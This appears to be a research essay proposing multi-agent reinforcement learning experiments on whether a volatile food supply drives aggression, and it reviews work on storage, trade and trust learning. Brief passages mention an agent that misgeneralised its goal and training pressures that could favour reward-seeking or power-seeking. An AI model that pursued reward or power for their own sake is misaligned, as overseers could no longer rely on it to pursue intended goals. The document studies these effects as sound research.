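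*Does Low Spoilage Under Cold Conditions Foster Cultural Complexity* (2024) offers example settings for storage and survival. It simulates foragers that store food, with spoilage probabilities from 0.2 to 0.5. An agent whose store falls below zero receives a 100-point penalty and its episode ends. Each agent trained alone, so these settings have not yet been tested with competing agents. Spoilage also reduces the usable supply. If an agent saves 10 apples from a rich period and a fifth of them rot, it eats 2 fewer than an agent with a steady supply and no need to save.

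If agents attack to protect themselves against future shortages, letting them store resources should reduce aggression, unless the stores themselves become targets. The experimenter should therefore test both a store that only its owner can access and one that an attacker can seize. If only the protected store reduces aggression, the agents were probably attacking to guard against shortages, but the seizable store gave them a new reason to attack.

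A survival threshold can be abrupt, as in the foraging simulation, or gradual. *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (2025) trains a lone agent to keep its health, food, drink and energy above half their maximum values. According to the text, the reward is positive only when all four are above that level, but the printed formula still gives 0.3 points when one is below, compared with 0.5 when none is. An experimenter who wants a strict threshold would therefore need a different formula.

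A study that uses a single survival threshold could support either hypothesis, depending on the threshold chosen. Suppose that an agent in the apple game dies if it eats fewer than 12 apples in a period and cannot store any. Two agents that split the low, steady supply get 10 each and die, while an agent with the patch to itself gets 20 and lives. In the low, variable versions, a poor period yields only 10 apples, so even an agent that has removed its rival will starve, and a rich period yields enough for both. The need to survive therefore gives agents a reason to fight in the low, steady version but not in the low, variable ones. If the threshold is 16 apples, it also gives them a reason to fight in the poor periods of the high, variable versions, where an equal split provides 15 each.

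To compare local with shared shocks, the experimenter would give each agent its own patch and toss either one coin per patch or one coin for both.

Agents could share in two ways. They could drop apples for others to collect, as agents do in *Emergent Resource Exchange and Tolerated Theft Behavior using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. Or they could sign a pact, after which the environment divides the harvest equally for a set number of periods. If agents sign pacts but rarely drop apples, the obstacle to sharing is that they can't rely on being repaid. Risk-neutral learners have no reason to sign, so the test of sharing needs a survival threshold or a reward based on long-run growth.

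### Which results would favour which model

| Result | Explanation it favours |
|---|---|
| Low, steady supply increases attacks, and swings add nothing once usable supply is equal | Scarcity |
| Alternating and coin-toss supplies increase attacks equally, almost all of them in poor periods | Temporary shortage, as in Chassang and Padró i Miquel's model |
| The coin-toss supply increases attacks most, they occur in rich periods too, and safe storage or a warning light reduces them | Insurance against disaster, as Ember and Ember proposed |
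| Wider independent swings lead to more pacts and fewer attacks, but shared swings don't | Pooling of risk, as in Peters and Adamou's model |
| Attacks become rarer when supply is high but identical at every level of variance | Scarcity, with learners that are indifferent to risk |

The third result would be the closest parallel to the ethnographic findings, but it would need a further check. Unpredictable rewards can slow learning, and agents may fight at different rates simply because they are at different stages of training. If the gap between the coin-toss and alternating groups closed with more training, it would be weak evidence that unpredictability itself affects fighting.

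Agents may also become aggressive without gaining anything from it. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) studies how traits spread during reinforcement learning. It uses the Price equation from evolutionary biology, which relates a trait's spread to its covariance with success. In one test, the researchers rewarded a simple policy for the hidden quality of its actions, and kept those rewards the same while changing how closely a trait was correlated with quality. The trait became more common when the correlation was positive and less common when it was negative. An agent in a volatile world might likewise learn to fire more because firing happened to accompany good foraging early in training.

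An experimenter could test whether a trained agent's attacks earn it apples by replacing each shot with a step of standing still. If the agent's harvest doesn't fall, the attacks weren't earning it any.

### Moving agents to a stable world

If the agents trained on the coin-toss supply do attack more, a transfer test would show whether they still do so once the supply is stable. The experimenter would freeze their policies, put them in a stable world, and compare their attack rate with that of agents trained there on the same average usable supply.

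Other work on reinforcement learning shows why such a test is needed. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) recall an agent that earned a reward for collecting a coin, but learned to run to the right instead of looking for the coin. Because the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, nobody could have told the difference by watching the agent in training. In the apple game, an agent might learn to fire when apples are few, or to fire whenever a rival is near. If rivals mostly meet in poor periods, when both crowd around the last apples, the two rules produce much the same behaviour. When a rival is near and apples are plentiful, only the second rule leads the agent to fire.

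Hamon and colleagues used a similar procedure when they moved evolved agents into small worlds with more or less food. To measure greed, they divided each test into windows of 20 steps and, among the windows in which an agent could see food, calculated the share in which it ate some. Aggression can be measured the same way, as the share of windows with a rival in view in which the agent fires.

Two things could distort the results. Agents from the volatile world have seen periods with 50 or 30 apples but never one with 40, so they might behave oddly in a steady world of 40 because it is new to them. Testing both sets of agents at 30, 40 and 50 apples would reveal this. Two agents from the volatile world could also provoke each other into a fight that neither would have started against a peaceful partner, so each agent should also face the same panel of frozen opponents, some peaceful and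 some aggressive.

If the volatile group keeps attacking, the experimenter can switch learning back on and count how many episodes it takes for the attacks to subside. Habits may long outlast their cause. In *In Trust We Survive*, Chen, Barbero and colleagues (2026) forced learners to be greedy for 200 episodes of a food-sharing game. Once free to choose, the learners recovered, but their success rate did not pass 90 percent until about episode 3,000. The researchers imposed that greed, so agents that had learned aggression from an unstable supply might unlearn it faster or more slowly.

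### Hunger that helped trade emerge

If aggression does increase with variance, giving agents a way to deal with the variance, such as trade, may work better than removing it. Johanson, Hughes and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Bartering Behaviour in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, built a world in which some agents are good at growing apples but prefer bananas, and others the reverse. Agents can carry fruit and offer to exchange it. An agent that eats nothing for 30 steps becomes hungry and then loses 1 point per step until it eats.

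Agents never learned to trade when the researchers removed the hunger penalty. Johanson and colleagues suggest that the penalty encourages agents to harvest and eat, and to carry surplus fruit in case they get hungry later. That surplus gives them something to trade. The threat of hunger therefore led these agents to trade, whereas in Gathering the only response to a shortage of apples was to use a weapon. The study measured trade, not attacks, so it doesn't show what hungry agents would do if they could choose between the two.

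In another part of the study, walls divided the map into a region rich in apples, a region rich in bananas, and a neutral region between them. The researchers reduced the number of trees in the neutral region. When it had half the usual number, its agents still sold only what they grew. When it had a quarter of the usual number, half of its agents became merchants, who bought fruit where it was cheap and sold it where it was expensive. They earned 22 to 32 percent more than neighbours who hadn't learned to do this. When it had a tenth, three quarters of its agents became merchants. Trade only partly offset the shortage. A 90 percent cut in trees reduced the average reward of the region's apple growers by 57 percent and that of its banana growers by 64 percent.

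Scarcity and variance changed together here. At the lowest setting, the neutral region had an average of 2.88 trees for each kind of fruit, but the number varied randomly between episodes, so some had one tree or none. If each possible site gets a tree independently and few do, the standard deviation is about 1.7 trees, or 59 percent of the average. With ten times as many trees, it would be at most 19 percent of the average. Either the low average or the greater risk of having no trees could have led agents to trade. Fixing the number of trees in each episode would separate the two.

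When the researchers removed the walls, two different prices still emerged at the lowest setting, but no agent became a merchant. Agents that could walk to the richer regions did well enough by growing fruit there.

### Trust as part of the learner

Designers can also change the learner. Emergent Trust Learning, the method that Chen and colleagues tested, gives each agent a number between −1 and 1 that represents its trust in those around it. Trust rises after good outcomes, such as finding plenty of food left nearby, and falls after bad ones. Trust affects how the agent acts and how much it experiments. The agent gets no reward for cooperating and doesn't need to know who the others are.

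In a grid world where harvested tiles need time to recover, agents with this addition had fewer conflicts per step across 30 runs than the same learners without it, and they left more resources on the map. A conflict here is a clash over the same resources, and the agents had no weapons, so the result is evidence about crowding and overuse more than about aggression.

The second test was a tower with four floors and one agent on each. A platform carries 4 units of food down from the top, and each agent can take up to 2. Everyone can eat if each takes 1, but if the top two agents take 2 each, nothing is left for those below. The total supply is constant, but the agents move to random floors after each round, so each agent's share is hard to predict. Agents with trust succeeded more than 90 percent of the time, while two standard kinds of learner never settled into cooperation. The trust-based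 agents also had a different memory and way of experimenting, so the test doesn't show how much trust itself contributed.

An unstable food supply could undermine Emergent Trust Learning. The agents infer trust from the food they find, so they could not tell a random drought from a neighbour taking too much. They also explore more while trust is unstable. The published rule raises their rate of random action by a tenth of its current value at each step, which could take it from 10 to 90 percent in 24 steps. Testing the method on the coin-toss supply would show whether it reduces conflict in the conditions where it might be needed most. A separate signal for droughts might keep the agents from losing trust in one another when one occurs.

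### Volatility within a world and variety between worlds

Developers often train an agent in many different environments, but this variety is separate from how stable the supply of resources is within each one. An agent could train in 100 worlds, each with a perfectly steady supply, or in a single world with repeated droughts.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, introduces a framework for measuring which pressures in training make a trait more common. It predicts that, with the same computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward for its own sake. *Physics of RL*, an earlier mathematical model, helps explain why. Suppose a developer divides a fixed amount of practice equally among 100 environments. A trick that works in only one of them gets a hundredth of the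 practice. If practising a general strategy in one environment counts a tenth as much in each of the others, the strategy gets about 11 times as much effective practice as the trick.

According to *Physics of RL*, the same reasoning could apply to power-seeking. It might also apply to a habit such as removing rivals before gathering food, if that is rewarded in most of the training worlds. But sharing could spread in the same way, so the effect of variety on aggression would depend on which strategy is more widely useful. The model makes strong assumptions, such as that practising the general strategy never improves the local tricks, and it does not cover food supplies specifically.

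An experiment could separate volatility, where supply changes within an episode, from one kind of variety, where supply differs between episodes. In one training set, every episode would mix periods of 50 and 30 apples at random. In the other, half of the episodes would have 50 apples in every period and half would have 30. Both sets have an overall average of 40 and a variance of 100, but agents in the second set can tell after one period how many apples each later period will have. If only the first set produced aggressive agents, a designer could still expose agents to rich and poor conditions, as long as supply stayed constant within each episode. The experimenter could then repeat both sets on one map and on 100 different maps to see whether broader variety changes the result.

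### Keeping some instability

Smoothing the supply completely would be a poor remedy even if variance did cause aggression. Real supplies fail, and an agent trained only on a steady supply would first face a shortage after training. Instability also teaches useful skills. The lone forager in *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* hunts cows that wander and temporarily run out in some areas, so it has to leave a patch and return later, which takes more memory than foraging from a supply that never moves.

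A designer could instead keep the shocks and give agents safe storage, warnings or binding pacts. The designer should then compare these agents with agents trained on a smooth supply, putting both through a drought more severe than either has seen. The smoothly trained agents might well look more peaceful until the drought begins. If they then fight and the others don't, smoothing the supply will only have postponed the conflict until after training.
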